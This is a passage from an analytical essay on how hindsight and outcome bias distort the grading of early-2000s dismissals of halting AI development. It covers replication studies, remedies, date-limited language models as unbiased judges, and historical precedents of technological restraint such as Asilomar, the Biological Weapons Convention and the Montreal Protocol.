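Other researchers have repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with mixed results. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, ran it with 890 people and found the bias, with an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations according to FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a register of replications. In a second study of 608 people, Chen's team repeated a 1977 experiment by Paul Slovic and Fischhoff on how people judge the results of scientific studies, and found an effect of 0.40.

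Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the same second experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference between judgements made with and without knowledge of the outcome. Their pooled comparisons showed an effect of 0.12 standard deviations. The register also lists a failed replication by Pinto from 2024, for a total of two failures and one success.

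Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, because Seda and colleagues' range for their pooled effect only reached 0.37, well below 0.60. Language doesn't look like the cause either, because Fischhoff got similar results in English and Hebrew.

A better candidate is how participants interpret the task. Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, tested 90 people on short scenarios with two possible outcomes. Participants who saw the actual outcome on the page gave it an average probability of 58.9 per cent, although the instructions told them to answer as if they didn't know it. Participants who had not learned the outcome gave it 49.8 per cent, so the first group showed ordinary hindsight bias. When the first group saw the same scenario again with the outcome removed from the page, their average fell to 49.2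 per cent, even though they still knew what had happened.

Salmen and colleagues concluded that people can ignore an outcome, at least for a while, but often don't because they take its presence on the page as a sign that the experimenter wants them to use it. If so, small differences in wording, layout or participants' expectations could produce a large bias in one laboratory and almost none in another. This may be why the replications' results differ, although the experiment didn't test that directly.

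Recent work has given more support to the memory component. In *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, 399 people recalled how confident they had been before a task, and their memories had shifted by 0.36 standard deviations towards how well they actually did. This is some evidence that the bias exists, but the memory component matters least for people who never made a forecast.

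Researchers also disagree about how general the bias is. Hartmut Blank, who co-wrote the 2007 overview, has come to doubt more that it is general. Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* reports that Blank and colleagues asked 351 scientists presenting posters at conferences how expected their own results had been. If hindsight bias affected the scientists, registering their predictions in advance should have given them some protection, but it made no difference (a correlation of −0.01). Blank's team concluded that psychologists had overestimated how general the bias is. Fischhoff's *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) takes the more traditional view that studies have found it in a wide variety of experiments and real settings.

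On this evidence, hindsight bias is a real risk, but its size in any particular case is uncertain. Nobody has measured it in readers of the dismissals. Unlike the students in these experiments, those readers have known the outcome for years, and many of them care about it.

### Judging a decision by its result

In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) tested whether a result changes people's opinion of a decision, and told participants the odds so that the result couldn't change their estimate of them. In one case, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition could have a bypass operation that would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients died from the operation. His doctor decided to operate. In one version the man survived, and in the other he died.

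Twenty students at the University of Pennsylvania rated the quality of thinking behind this and other medical decisions, from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The doctor's decision averaged 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched pairs, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher when the decision succeeded. Each student saw both versions, well apart in the list, and many remembered and repeated their first answer, which probably made the difference smaller. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether the outcome should have counted. Seven said it should not, but they had also rated the successful decisions higher.

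People judging a medical case may suspect that the doctor knew more than the description revealed. Baron and Hershey removed this ground for suspicion in another experiment, in which 40 participants judged simple gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel. A man could choose between $200 and an 80 per cent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated the decision to gamble 7.5 on average if he won and −6.5 if he lost.

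In the same experiment, the result of the option *not* chosen also affected people's ratings. When the man took the safe $200, participants rated his decision at 15.1 if they learned that the gamble would have lost and at 9.3 if it would have won. Nobody can find out what a serious campaign for a halt in 2001 would have achieved, so graders of the advice not to campaign have to imagine it, and their opinion of the advice may likewise depend on what they imagine.

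Outcome bias has replicated better than hindsight bias. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart operation case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. The effect was between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations, larger than in the original. It was still 0.64 standard deviations among participants who said outcomes should not count.

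Baron and Hershey allowed one proper use of outcomes, which is when a judge doesn't know what the decision maker knew. A bad result is then some evidence that the decision maker ignored a warning. This is why governments investigate crashes more often than safe landings. Outcomes are much less useful for judging the dismissals, because the people who made them published their reasons, which anyone can check directly.

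### Remedies and the evidence for them

Warning people about hindsight bias doesn't reduce it. Fischhoff's 2025 review found that warnings had no discernible effect, and Salmen's participants showed the bias even though researchers had explained it to them at the start. In the 2026 study of confidence, training people to judge their own abilities better didn't reduce the bias either. Yudkowsky described the Gurkha experiment in his GreaterWrong essay *Hindsight bias*, but knowing about the bias would not protect him or his readers from it.

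Expertise doesn't reliably reduce hindsight bias. Roese and Vohs cite a 1991 pooled analysis that linked expertise with less bias, and a larger one from 2004 that found no connection. An AI researcher is more likely than a lay reader to understand the technical parts of the dismissals, but may be just as likely to think the outcome was obvious.

The most consistently effective way to reduce hindsight bias, according to Roese and Vohs, is to argue for an outcome that did not happen. In a 1988 study they describe, doctors read a patient's symptoms, a list of possible diagnoses and the diagnosis that proved correct. Some had to give a reason why each diagnosis might have been true. These doctors still showed hindsight bias, but less than the others.

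The method can backfire if people have to think of too many alternatives. In several experiments, participants who had to think of ten ways things could have gone differently found it hard, and took the difficulty as a sign that the actual outcome had been likely. Bias fell among participants who needed only two, which they found easy. Roese and Vohs therefore recommend thinking of no more than two or three alternatives.

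Imagining an alternative outcome can also increase hindsight bias if the explanation for it is too satisfying. Saying that a tennis player would have won if she had trained harder also explains why she lost, which makes her defeat seem more inevitable.

A person grading the claim that no coalition could form might therefore write down two routes to a halt that were conceivable in 2001. In one, an early AI system causes a disaster that frightens governments into a treaty. In the other, chips stop improving around 2010, as Joy had expected until 1999, and AI stays in a few large laboratories that governments can inspect. The grader doesn't need to think either route was probable, because the purpose is to recover some of the uncertainty that a reader had at the time.

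A person who doesn't know the outcome can't be biased by it. A hospital could review a decision by giving other doctors only the patient's notes up to that point. In the X-ray case, reviewers would look at the first image mixed in with images of healthy people, without knowing which patient later had a tumour. This would also prevent outcome bias. Science-Based Medicine's *Outcome Bias in Clinical Decision Making and the Assessment of Our Peers* warns that this bias may make doctors less willing to recommend appropriate tests and treatments after a bad result.

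Blind review of the dismissals is hard to arrange because almost any competent reader knows that AI development continued. An organiser could remove the names and replace AI with an invented technology, but readers would then be unable to use their knowledge of computers, which they need to judge whether Yudkowsky's argument about hardware was sound.

The results of Salmen and colleagues suggest an easier partial remedy: leave the outcome out of the materials, even when everyone knows it. Graders would read the 2001 text without an introduction about later events and write down their judgement before discussing what happened. The order may matter, because when the study's participants judged the scenarios again two weeks later, their answers resembled the last ones they had given, whether or not those had been biased. But the participants had learned the outcomes of unfamiliar scenarios only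 minutes before setting them aside. Setting aside more than twenty years of AI history is probably harder.

What graders read first can also bias them. The doctoral thesis *I knew it all along* found that authors with more hindsight bias wrote more distorted articles, and that reading such an article can increase the reader's own bias. A grader who first meets the dismissals in a recent article about how wrong or how prophetic they were is therefore at greater risk of hindsight bias.

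Courts often have to judge past conduct by what people could have known then. In the United States, an inventor can't patent something that would have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field before the filing date. Judges know that most inventions look obvious once someone has explained them, so they also consider evidence from the time, such as whether others had tried to solve the same problem and failed.

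The equivalent check for the dismissals is to look at what contemporaries wrote. If a critic made an objection in 2001, a careful author could have thought of it. If many well-informed critics wanted to refute the argument and all missed an objection, it probably wasn't obvious.

American company law avoids outcome bias through the business judgement rule. Courts presume that directors acted in good faith and on adequate information, and unless a shareholder can rebut this, judges don't ask whether the decision was wise. They look mainly at how the directors decided rather than at how the decision turned out.

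By a similar standard, Yudkowsky would get some credit for disclosing his interest in the question and conceding several points to the other side. But the rule is too lenient for grading arguments, because a writer can be open and polite and still make a bad inference. Courts also defer to directors partly because companies have to take risks, whereas it is fair to ask an author who calls something impossible to prove it.

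Forbidding hindsight bias by law doesn't remove it. Roese and Vohs note that in many countries the law allows courts to judge defendants only by what they could reasonably have known, but that experiments still find hindsight bias in judgements of defendants' conduct. A juror who hears that rule is in much the same position as Fischhoff's students, who couldn't follow a similar instruction. Changing the evidence that judges see seems more promising. Fischhoff's review also suggests helping people to reconstruct the perspective of the time, which for the dismissals means going back to the record of 2001 and 2008.

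### Language models that stop at a given year

A language model trained only on text from before 2002 would, in theory, be ideal for judging these forecasts, because its training data could not include what happened next. Prompting an ordinary model to answer as if it were 2001 is no substitute, because its training data already includes the outcome. Economists have the same problem, which they call *lookahead bias*, when they test whether a model can predict share prices from old news.

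Suitable models now exist. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) built ChronoGPT-Instruct, a series with one model for each year from 1999 to 2024, including 2001 and 2008. *DatedGPT* (2026) presents another series whose models each have a cut-off year.

He and colleagues tested for leaks by giving each model a list of American presidents and asking it to fill in the next name. No model correctly named a president elected after its cut-off. The 2001 model, for example, gave Bill Clinton as the winner of the 2008 election. But the models also made mistakes about elections before their cut-offs. The 2016 model gave George W. Bush as the winner in 2008. Because of such mistakes, the models' failure to name later presidents is only weak evidence that nothing leaked.

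The main obstacle to using these models as judges is their lack of ability. The underlying ChronoGPT models were trained on about 70 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), while Qwen-1.5-1.8B-Chat, an ordinary model of similar size, was trained on about 31 times as many. In comparisons with Qwen, an automatic evaluator chose the 1999 ChronoGPT model's answers only 12.6 per cent of the time, and the 2005 model's 13.2 per cent. Qwen is itself very small by 2026 standards, and a model that loses to it this often can't be trusted to find a gap in a long argument about international politics and computer hardware.

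More computing power would help only up to a point, because nobody can produce more text from 2001. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper by the same team, lists the two main obstacles as limited historical text and the cost of computing.

Later knowledge can also enter a model through the examples that teach it to answer questions. For this training, He and colleagues used more than 425,000 examples, some written by GPT-3, and had a modern model, GPT-4.1, remove those with any sign of knowledge from after 1999. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) argue that such screening isn't enough, because modern habits of thought and expression can remain in answers that mention no modern facts.

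Luo and colleagues' own model, TypewriterLM, has a cut-off of 1913. For its training, they accepted only answers made up of words from a historical source, plus a short list of grammatical words. The model still gave answers about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced these answers to journals that libraries had catalogued under the year of their first issue. They also mention Talkie-1930, a larger model that correctly identified who was US president in 1936, although its training text was supposed to end in 1930.

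Measured leaks were rare in the historical models that Luo and colleagues tested, which gave fully correct answers to at most 0.1 per cent of questions about events after their cut-offs. But TypewriterLM also answered only 6.2 per cent of questions about *earlier* events fully correctly, and Talkie-1930 only 34.5 per cent. The researchers add that their tests may miss subtler leaks, such as later social values. These are more worrying for the dismissals, because a judge could have picked up a modern attitude to AI risk without knowing about any particular event after 2001.

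Training a model on text from a narrow range of dates can help it learn what words meant at the time. *NoLBERT* (2025) gives the example of "running a program", which meant organising an event in the early 1900s and executing computer code by the end of the century. A model trained on text from the whole period may confuse the two meanings. The associations of "AI" have also changed since 2001, and a model trained only on text from around that time could show how people used the term then.

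These models are probably most useful at present for helping a historian find out what was commonly said at a certain date, if the historian checks the answers against documents. Even a much better model would mostly reproduce what people were writing in 2001, and few were writing about a halt to AI. A fair grade for a forecast depends on what a careful person could have worked out from the evidence at the time, which may have been quite different.

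### Why the bias can run both ways

In Fischhoff's first experiment, each group rated the ending it had read as more likely, whether or not it was true. People who grade the dismissals are in a similar position, except that both outcomes they know about are real. They will tend to find the dismissals far-sighted if they think mainly about the absence of a halt, and blind if they think mainly about the movement for one and Yudkowsky's place in it.

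The two distortions probably differ in size. Suppose a reader in 2001 would have given a 95 per cent chance that no worldwide halt would happen by 2026. If knowing the outcome doubles the odds, as it did on average in Fischhoff's experiment, they go from 19:1 to 38:1, and the probability rises only to about 97 per cent. Now suppose the same reader would have given a 5 per cent chance that a well-informed campaign for a halt would appear, which is a generous reading of Yudkowsky's "spectacularly unlikely". Doubling those odds raises the probability to nearly 10 per cent. Fischhoff found larger effects for unlikely outcomes, and the largest effect in his data would raise the original 5 per cent to about 16 per cent.

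These numbers are only illustrative, because none of the outcomes Fischhoff studied started out as likely as 95 per cent. They suggest that hindsight bias adds little to the credit for predicting no halt, since that was an easy forecast. It can have a much larger effect on Yudkowsky's failed forecast about campaigners, by making it look careless.

Outcome bias is harder to predict, because people don't agree on whether the outcome is good. Readers who believe that AI is now heading for disaster will see the advice against a halt as a serious mistake, while those who expect AI to cure diseases will see the same advice as wise. Both groups are judging a decision made in 2001 by an outcome they can only forecast.

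These opposite pressures do not necessarily cancel out, because they can affect different claims. A grader might give too much credit to the claim that no coalition could form and too little to the claim that campaigning does harm. The average might then look balanced although both grades are wrong.

An organiser with enough graders could measure the problem. Half of them, chosen at random, would read the 2001 text with a note that no halt has happened, and the other half would read it with a note that its author later campaigned for one. All of them would grade the quality of the reasoning. Most would already know both facts, but Salmen's results suggest that the note they read would still influence their grades. A large gap between the two groups' grades would show that the graders were responding to the notes as well as to the argument.

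## What could be known about technological restraint in 2001 and 2008

In judging what each dismissal's author should have known about past attempts to hold back technology, a grader should count only what was public when the text appeared. The grader should find out both what the author knew and what a careful search would have found. Not having looked is no excuse for missing evidence that was easy to find, but an author can't be blamed for missing evidence that was still secret.

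*Foresight—and Hindsight*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, covers both what officials considered before the attacks of September 2001 and what they could have worked out. The commissioners found that in August 1999, analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration had considered a suicide hijacking but thought it unlikely, because hijackers who died could not bargain for the release of prisoners. The CIA's Counterterrorist Center had not used the usual methods for anticipating a surprise attack to study aircraft as weapons. The commissioners believed that if it had, it would soon have noticed that plotters needed suicide attackers who could fly large jets.

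### Signals and noise

Even public evidence may have been hard to recognise. Wohlstetter (1962), in *Pearl Harbor*, studied why the Japanese attack of 1941 surprised the United States although American intelligence could read Japanese codes. She distinguished *signals*, the clues that point to what is coming, from *noise*, the much larger number of clues that are irrelevant or point elsewhere. She wrote, in a passage the 9/11 Commission quotes, that a signal is "always crystal clear" after the event but has conflicting meanings beforehand. Richard Clarke, who had coordinated counter-terrorism at the White House, told the commission that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one speculative theory among many. The government was receiving tens of thousands, and probably hundreds of thousands, of threat reports.

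The evidence on restraint was also mixed in 2001. India and Pakistan had tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and the US Senate had rejected the test ban treaty the following year. But South Africa had dismantled its nuclear arsenal, and industrial countries had almost stopped making the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Nobody knew which of these events was the best guide to AI. Failures of restraint were also easier to see, since a nuclear test is more likely to make headlines than a government's decision not to build a bomb.

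### Five precedents

| Precedent | What people agreed to stop | How well it held | Public by 2001 | New by 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA moratorium, 1974–75 | Two kinds of gene-splicing experiment, for about seven months | No known breach in open science | The whole episode, and the later view that the fears were exaggerated | An organiser's doubts that it could be repeated |
| Biological Weapons Convention, signed 1972 | Developing, making and stockpiling the weapons | The Soviet Union and Iraq had secret programmes | Both secret programmes | Failure of talks on inspections; evidence that Iraq's programme had ended |
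| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force 1970 | The spread of nuclear weapons to more states | Spread was slower than experts had feared | Eight nuclear-armed states | Libya's renunciation in 2003; North Korea's test in 2006 |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Making chemicals that damage the ozone layer | Well, with some smuggling | Near-complete phase-out of the main chemicals in industrial countries | Nearly every country had joined |
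| Bans on human cloning, from the late 1990s | Producing cloned babies | No confirmed birth | A European treaty and some national laws | A non-binding United Nations declaration |

### The biologists' pause

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice together DNA from different species, making what they call recombinant DNA. Some feared that they might turn a harmless bacterium into one that causes disease. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He dropped the experiment after a colleague objected.

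In July 1974 Berg and other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to stop two types of experiment until an international conference could assess the risks. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes these as giving bacteria an antibiotic resistance that their species did not already have, and joining genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small loops of DNA that bacteria can copy. Many scientists protested, but all of them complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and decided, though not unanimously, that the work should resume under strict rules.

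The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued the rules in 1976, matching each type of experiment to a level of containment. For some experiments, researchers had to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. No law enforced the rules, but the NIH paid for most of the research and could withhold its money. According to the National Library of Medicine, scientists were also already used to guidance from NIH committees.

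The moratorium on recombinant DNA research was well known in 2001. *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer 1995) had reviewed it for its twentieth anniversary, and Kurzweil praised it in 2005. It is good evidence that capable researchers in many countries can stop promising work because of an undemonstrated risk, which is more than the dismissals of relinquishment would lead one to expect. But few scientists were involved, one agency funded most of them, and useful products were still about ten years away. They also gave up very little, and only for months, so the moratorium is a precedent for a pause but not for relinquishment.

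What happened after the 1974 moratorium could also have made readers in 2001 less inclined to listen to Joy. Berg and Singer reported that researchers had done millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health, and that most scientists had come to agree with those who had seen no risk. A reader might have concluded that scientists' warnings tend to be exaggerated. But calling the moratorium a mistake on these grounds would be outcome bias, because nobody had the data in 1974.

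Compliance may also not have been universal. The Soviet Union was then setting up a secret biological weapons programme, which aimed, among other things, to genetically engineer microbes to resist antibiotics, much like the first type of experiment in Berg's letter. The published history doesn't show that Soviet scientists did such work during those seven months, but outsiders could confirm compliance only in laboratories whose work they could see. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, notes that Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against biological weapons, was not at Asilomar, and thinks he would have helped the others understand that threat.

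In a 2008 essay for *Nature*, Berg asked whether a meeting like Asilomar could settle the controversies of the day. InsideHook's *Revisiting the Conference That Shaped Genetic Engineering* reports that he was sceptical.

### The treaty that the Soviet Union broke

Joy's best example of relinquishment, biological weapons, was weaker than he made it sound. He said the United States gave them up for security reasons, but those were not the only ones. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* describes how President Nixon was under pressure at home and abroad over the use of tear gas and defoliants in Vietnam when he ended the offensive programme in November 1969. He signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975.

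The Soviet Union also signed the treaty but did not comply. Davis (1999) wrote in *Nuclear blindness* that the Soviet Union regarded the treaty as worthless and did not believe the United States would be foolish enough to disarm. In 1973 and 1974 the Politburo, the country's top leadership, created an organisation now known as Biopreparat to develop and produce biological weapons behind a front of civilian biotechnology. Biopreparat had 52 sites, and civilian work never made up much more than 15 per cent of the activity at any of them. Davis estimated that the system employed at least 50,000 people at its height, and the defence ministry's own facilities another 15,000. At least nine sites could each produce hundreds of tons of agent. By 1985 the Soviet Union had long-range missiles that could carry plague.

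Other governments had reason to suspect the Soviet programme long before they had proof. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* recounts that the authorities blamed contaminated meat and refused to let independent scientists investigate. Proof came when a laboratory director, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989 and a former senior deputy director of Biopreparat did the same in 1992. According to *A Historical Review of Military Medical Strategies for Fighting Infectious Diseases*, the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed since the treaty began.

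An author who praised the treaty in 1985 could not have known the scale of the Soviet deception, but Joy, writing in 2000, could have read about it in Davis's article, published the previous summer in a journal of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Joy does not mention the Soviet programme, although an endnote in his essay cites a 1999 talk on biological weapons by Meselson, who had led an investigation of the Sverdlovsk leak. Joy was therefore close to the evidence, and leaving it out is a serious fault by the standard of a careful search.

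The same evidence would have helped Joy's critics more than the nuclear examples that More and Yudkowsky chose. The treaty banned development itself, the world's leading military powers had signed it, and one of the two strongest cheated on a huge scale under cover of legitimate research. Civilian and military AI are similarly hard to tell apart. But the treaty had no inspections, so its failure is weak evidence about a ban with inspections, and Joy had called for strict verification.

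In July 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement that would have added inspections to the treaty, which made Joy's plan look less realistic. Iraq became a more encouraging case. It had also built biological weapons after the treaty, and by its own account had 25 missiles with biological warheads ready for use in 1990. When Davis wrote in 1999, United Nations inspectors had no confidence that the programme had ended. In 2004 the American-led Iraq Survey Group reported finding no direct evidence of plans for a new programme after 1996. A careful reader in 2001 would probably have thought that inspections in Iraq had failed, but by 2008 there was good reason to think that the inspections and the pressure behind them had largely worked.

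Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, take a more favorable view of the treaty and stress that in its fifty years there is no documented case of one state attacking another with a biological weapon. This record would do little to answer Yudkowsky's argument, because he feared an AI that could act by itself, and a rule that prevents use but not development would come too late.

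### Nuclear weapons spread slowly

In 1963 President Kennedy warned of a world in which 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons. Many people shared his view that further spread was likely or even inevitable, according to the History News Network. Nye (2024), who ran President Carter's policy on the spread of nuclear weapons, recalls forecasts from the 1970s that by 1990 as many as 46 countries would be extracting plutonium, which can be used in bombs, from used reactor fuel. By 2001 only eight states had nuclear weapons.

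By 2001, several countries had given up nuclear weapons or programmes to develop them. Brookings lists South Africa, which dismantled a small arsenal, and Argentina and Brazil, which ended their weapons programmes as they moved from military to civilian rule. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had agreed to the removal of Soviet weapons from their territory. A careful author could therefore have known that experts had been too pessimistic about restraint at least once.

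The treaty's growth is also relevant to Yudkowsky's objection that no "we" existed to relinquish anything. Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* compares the early treaty to a white picket fence. It had no effective verification, and eight important states stayed outside: France, China, Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa. Five of the eight had joined by the end of 1998. A coalition can evidently start weak and incomplete and grow over decades, although India, Israel and Pakistan used that time to build bombs.

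The nuclear record was still discouraging for anyone who wanted a technology never to be built. No state had to forgo nuclear weapons before the first one existed, and the treaty let five countries keep theirs. Joy himself supplied some of the evidence against his position. The Manhattan Project began out of fear that Hitler would get the bomb, and when Germany surrendered, some of the physicists thought the work should perhaps stop. Robert Oppenheimer argued for continuing, and Joy suspected the real reason was momentum, since the first test was close. Joy also thought control had been easier in 1945, partly because radioactivity made tests easy to detect.

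Events between 2001 and 2008 gave some support to both sides of the argument over technological restraint. Libya agreed to give up its nuclear weapons programme in 2003. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty the same year and tested a bomb in 2006. Neither country's case should have changed a careful reader's mind very much.

### Ozone and cloning

The Montreal Protocol was the best evidence that nearly the whole world can give up a profitable product. Governments agreed to it in 1987, two years after British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. It limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans, and later amendments turned the limits into a phase-out. Industrial countries had almost stopped making CFCs by 1996. Developing countries had more time to comply and received money to help them.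 Members restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a reason to join.

All of this was public in 2001, and it counts against any general claim that rival states cannot agree to give up something useful. But it is a much weaker guide to AI. Chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs, so consumers gave up little. The protocol could also work despite some cheating, whereas relinquishment as Yudkowsky defined it allows none. Smugglers sold banned CFCs in the 1990s, but the ozone layer could still recover if most production stopped.

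Human cloning became a practical concern in February 1997, when Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep. In January 1998, the Council of Europe opened for signature a treaty against cloning human beings. Some countries passed their own bans, but the US Congress never agreed on a federal one. A company linked to a religious sect claimed in 2002 that it had produced a cloned baby, but never offered proof. In 2005, the United Nations adopted a nonbinding declaration against human cloning by a divided vote.

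By 2008 nobody had shown that a cloned child existed, so human cloning is the only one of the five cases in which restraint may have met Yudkowsky's standard of "not even once". In 2001 the bans on human cloning were too new to show much, and even by 2008 it was hard to tell how much they had contributed, because cloning often failed in animals and few people had a strong reason to want a cloned child. A country that bans human cloning also has little to fear from a rival that permits it.

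Someone who knew all five cases could reasonably have thought that a permanent, universal ban on AI was very unlikely to succeed, because none of the earlier agreements had permanently kept a technology with large military or commercial value from every capable party. But they could not reasonably have said that the world never restrains valuable technologies, or that it could never manage a pause. How well the record supported a writer's dismissal depends on which of these claims the writer was making.

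### Who thought restraint could work

Some scientists had already called for restraint when Joy wrote. He cited the physicist Hans Bethe, a senior member of the Manhattan Project, who on the fiftieth anniversary of Hiroshima called on all scientists to stop work on nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. Bethe was appealing to individual conscience. Such an appeal can slow a project, but it fails if enough capable people reject it.

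The best-known books on the subject came out between 2002 and 2004, so they matter for judging Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter but not his 2001 text. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), the political scientist Francis Fukuyama argued that governments could control biotechnology, since they already restricted nuclear weapons, ballistic missiles, some drugs and the trade in human organs. He warned that believing technology to be unstoppable could make it so. He admitted that no rule is perfectly enforced, but noted that countries outlaw murder even though murders still happen. This is a good answer for most technologies, where each violation does limited damage, but it doesn't address Yudkowsky's argument, in which a single violation could cause an irreversible catastrophe.

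Bill McKibben, an environmental writer, opposed human genetic engineering, advanced robotics and nanotechnology in *Enough* (2003). His historical examples included Japan, which largely gave up guns for more than two centuries, and China, which abandoned its great ocean voyages in the fifteenth century. He also described the Amish, who decide as a community which inventions to accept. These examples show that people can refuse a useful technology for a long time. But Japan and China restrained only themselves, and both later met foreign powers that had not held back. The forecasts that AI development could not be given up predicted a similar outcome.

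In *Catastrophe* (2004), the American judge Richard Posner wanted governments to weigh the costs and benefits of reducing each catastrophic risk, including dangerous AI, and to review hazardous research before it went ahead. He did not propose that humanity give up a whole field, but his book is evidence that a respected lawyer thought officials could restrain some research.

### Lists of abandoned technologies

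*Is Technology Inevitable?*, an undated list compiled outside academic publishing, covers technologies and research that Americans had stopped "in this century". Its examples run from radium watch dials to projects of the 1990s, so it probably dates from before 2001. They include DDT, leaded petrol, supersonic airliners, medical experiments on people without their consent, and a plan to fertilise the Pacific with iron. The list also includes a giant particle accelerator in Texas, which Congress cancelled mainly because of its cost. Most of the examples are national decisions, which leave other countries free to continue.

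Researchers began to collect such cases with AI in mind much later. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by Matthijs Maas, who studies law and AI governance, describes about twenty, a sample of a longer list. Some are long delays, such as English investors' neglect of mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. Others are projects that governments dropped, such as nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological "death dust" and a Soviet forerunner of the internet. Edward Teller, who helped invent the hydrogen bomb, proposed a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. Maas also counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered, most of which they abandoned.

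The main objection to this list is that many of the projects may have stopped because they didn't work or cost too much. Electric cars in the early twentieth century couldn't go far because their batteries stored little energy. This seems a better explanation for why American drivers turned away from them than Maas's suggestion that it was partly because petrol cars seemed more masculine. Teller's bomb would have had hardly any military use. If governments drop only what they don't want, we can learn little from their record about whether they would give up AI, which they want very much.

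Maas accepts that motives are hard to establish, but he thinks people can also make the opposite mistake of assuming, once a state has abandoned a technology, that it could never have worked and that the state would otherwise have raced for it. The American biological weapons programme supports him. Davis wrote that Nixon's announcement left the impression that the programme had failed to produce usable weapons. But the army had approved seven agents, and a plant in Arkansas could make 650 tons a month.

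Abandoned technologies are also easy to overlook. The hydrogen bomb is famous, but few people know about weapons that were planned and never built, and some proposals left no public record. Anyone relying on the examples that come to mind would therefore underestimate how often restraint happens. This problem applied to the dismissals, which had no survey to correct it. Its effect on the odds of restraint for AI is harder to judge, because nobody has a complete list of the technologies that people wanted to stop and couldn't. Maas expected AI to be harder to restrain than most of his cases, because it yields profits at intermediate stages and no single institution controls it.

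*What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, by Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, examines three technologies with large potential benefits, to avoid the objection about worthless technologies. They are geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Geoengineering might reduce damage from global warming by $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year, at about a thousandth of the cost, but climate scientists and activists have prevented most research. Safety rules have made nuclear plants in the United States about ten times as expensive to build, and Italy banned nuclear power. Challenge trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month, but researchers held the first one only after regulators had approved several vaccines.

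The organisation found that social norms can be a strong deterrent, especially when regulation backs them up. It also noticed that regulators tend to be cautious because they are blamed for harmful approvals but get little credit for good ones. A ban on deployment can also slow development, because builders learn less and costs stay high. But norms among scientists can be fragile. After the editor of a leading climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, the number of papers on it rose more than twentyfold within two years.

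AI Impacts' biggest doubt about its own analysis is who would have gained from the technologies. Geoengineering might save society trillions, but no company could collect the money, so any one developer's incentive may have been much smaller than the total savings. AI companies, by contrast, can sell what they make. AI Impacts also notes that the harm from nuclear power grows with the number of plants, whereas one powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. If so, restraint as strong as that on nuclear power would still be inadequate.

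Neither collection existed in 2008, so it would be unfair to blame anyone for not having read it, but many of the facts were already available. A diligent author could have learned that most states that considered nuclear weapons had given them up, that nuclear aircraft never went into service, and that the rising cost of reactors had held back nuclear power since about 1970. In the early 1990s the Pentagon's research agency had also cut short a ten-year programme to build "machines that think", although it did so because its funding priorities changed, not out of caution. The covid case came later. Collecting the older cases would have taken weeks of work in several fields of history. That is a lot to ask for one sentence in a chapter, but it is reasonable when the sentence claims that something is impossible.

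## The growth of computing power as a test of what was foreseeable

In 2001, Yudkowsky could look up the history of restraint, but he could only forecast the hardware that AI would need. In claim 2, he predicted that growing computing power would eventually bring AI within reach of "a lone hacker in a basement", and much of his case against partial bans depends on that prediction. Today's most capable models come out of data centres that cost billions of dollars, which no lone hacker can build, but this alone doesn't show that he should have predicted otherwise.

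### Three tests of foreseeability

A grader can apply three tests to a change that an old forecast missed:

- *Prior knowledge:* was the fact already public when the author wrote?
- *Contemporary prediction:* did anyone at the time predict the change and give reasons that others could check?
- *Reasonable weight:* would a forecaster who admitted how little anyone knew have given the change a noticeable probability, say one in ten?

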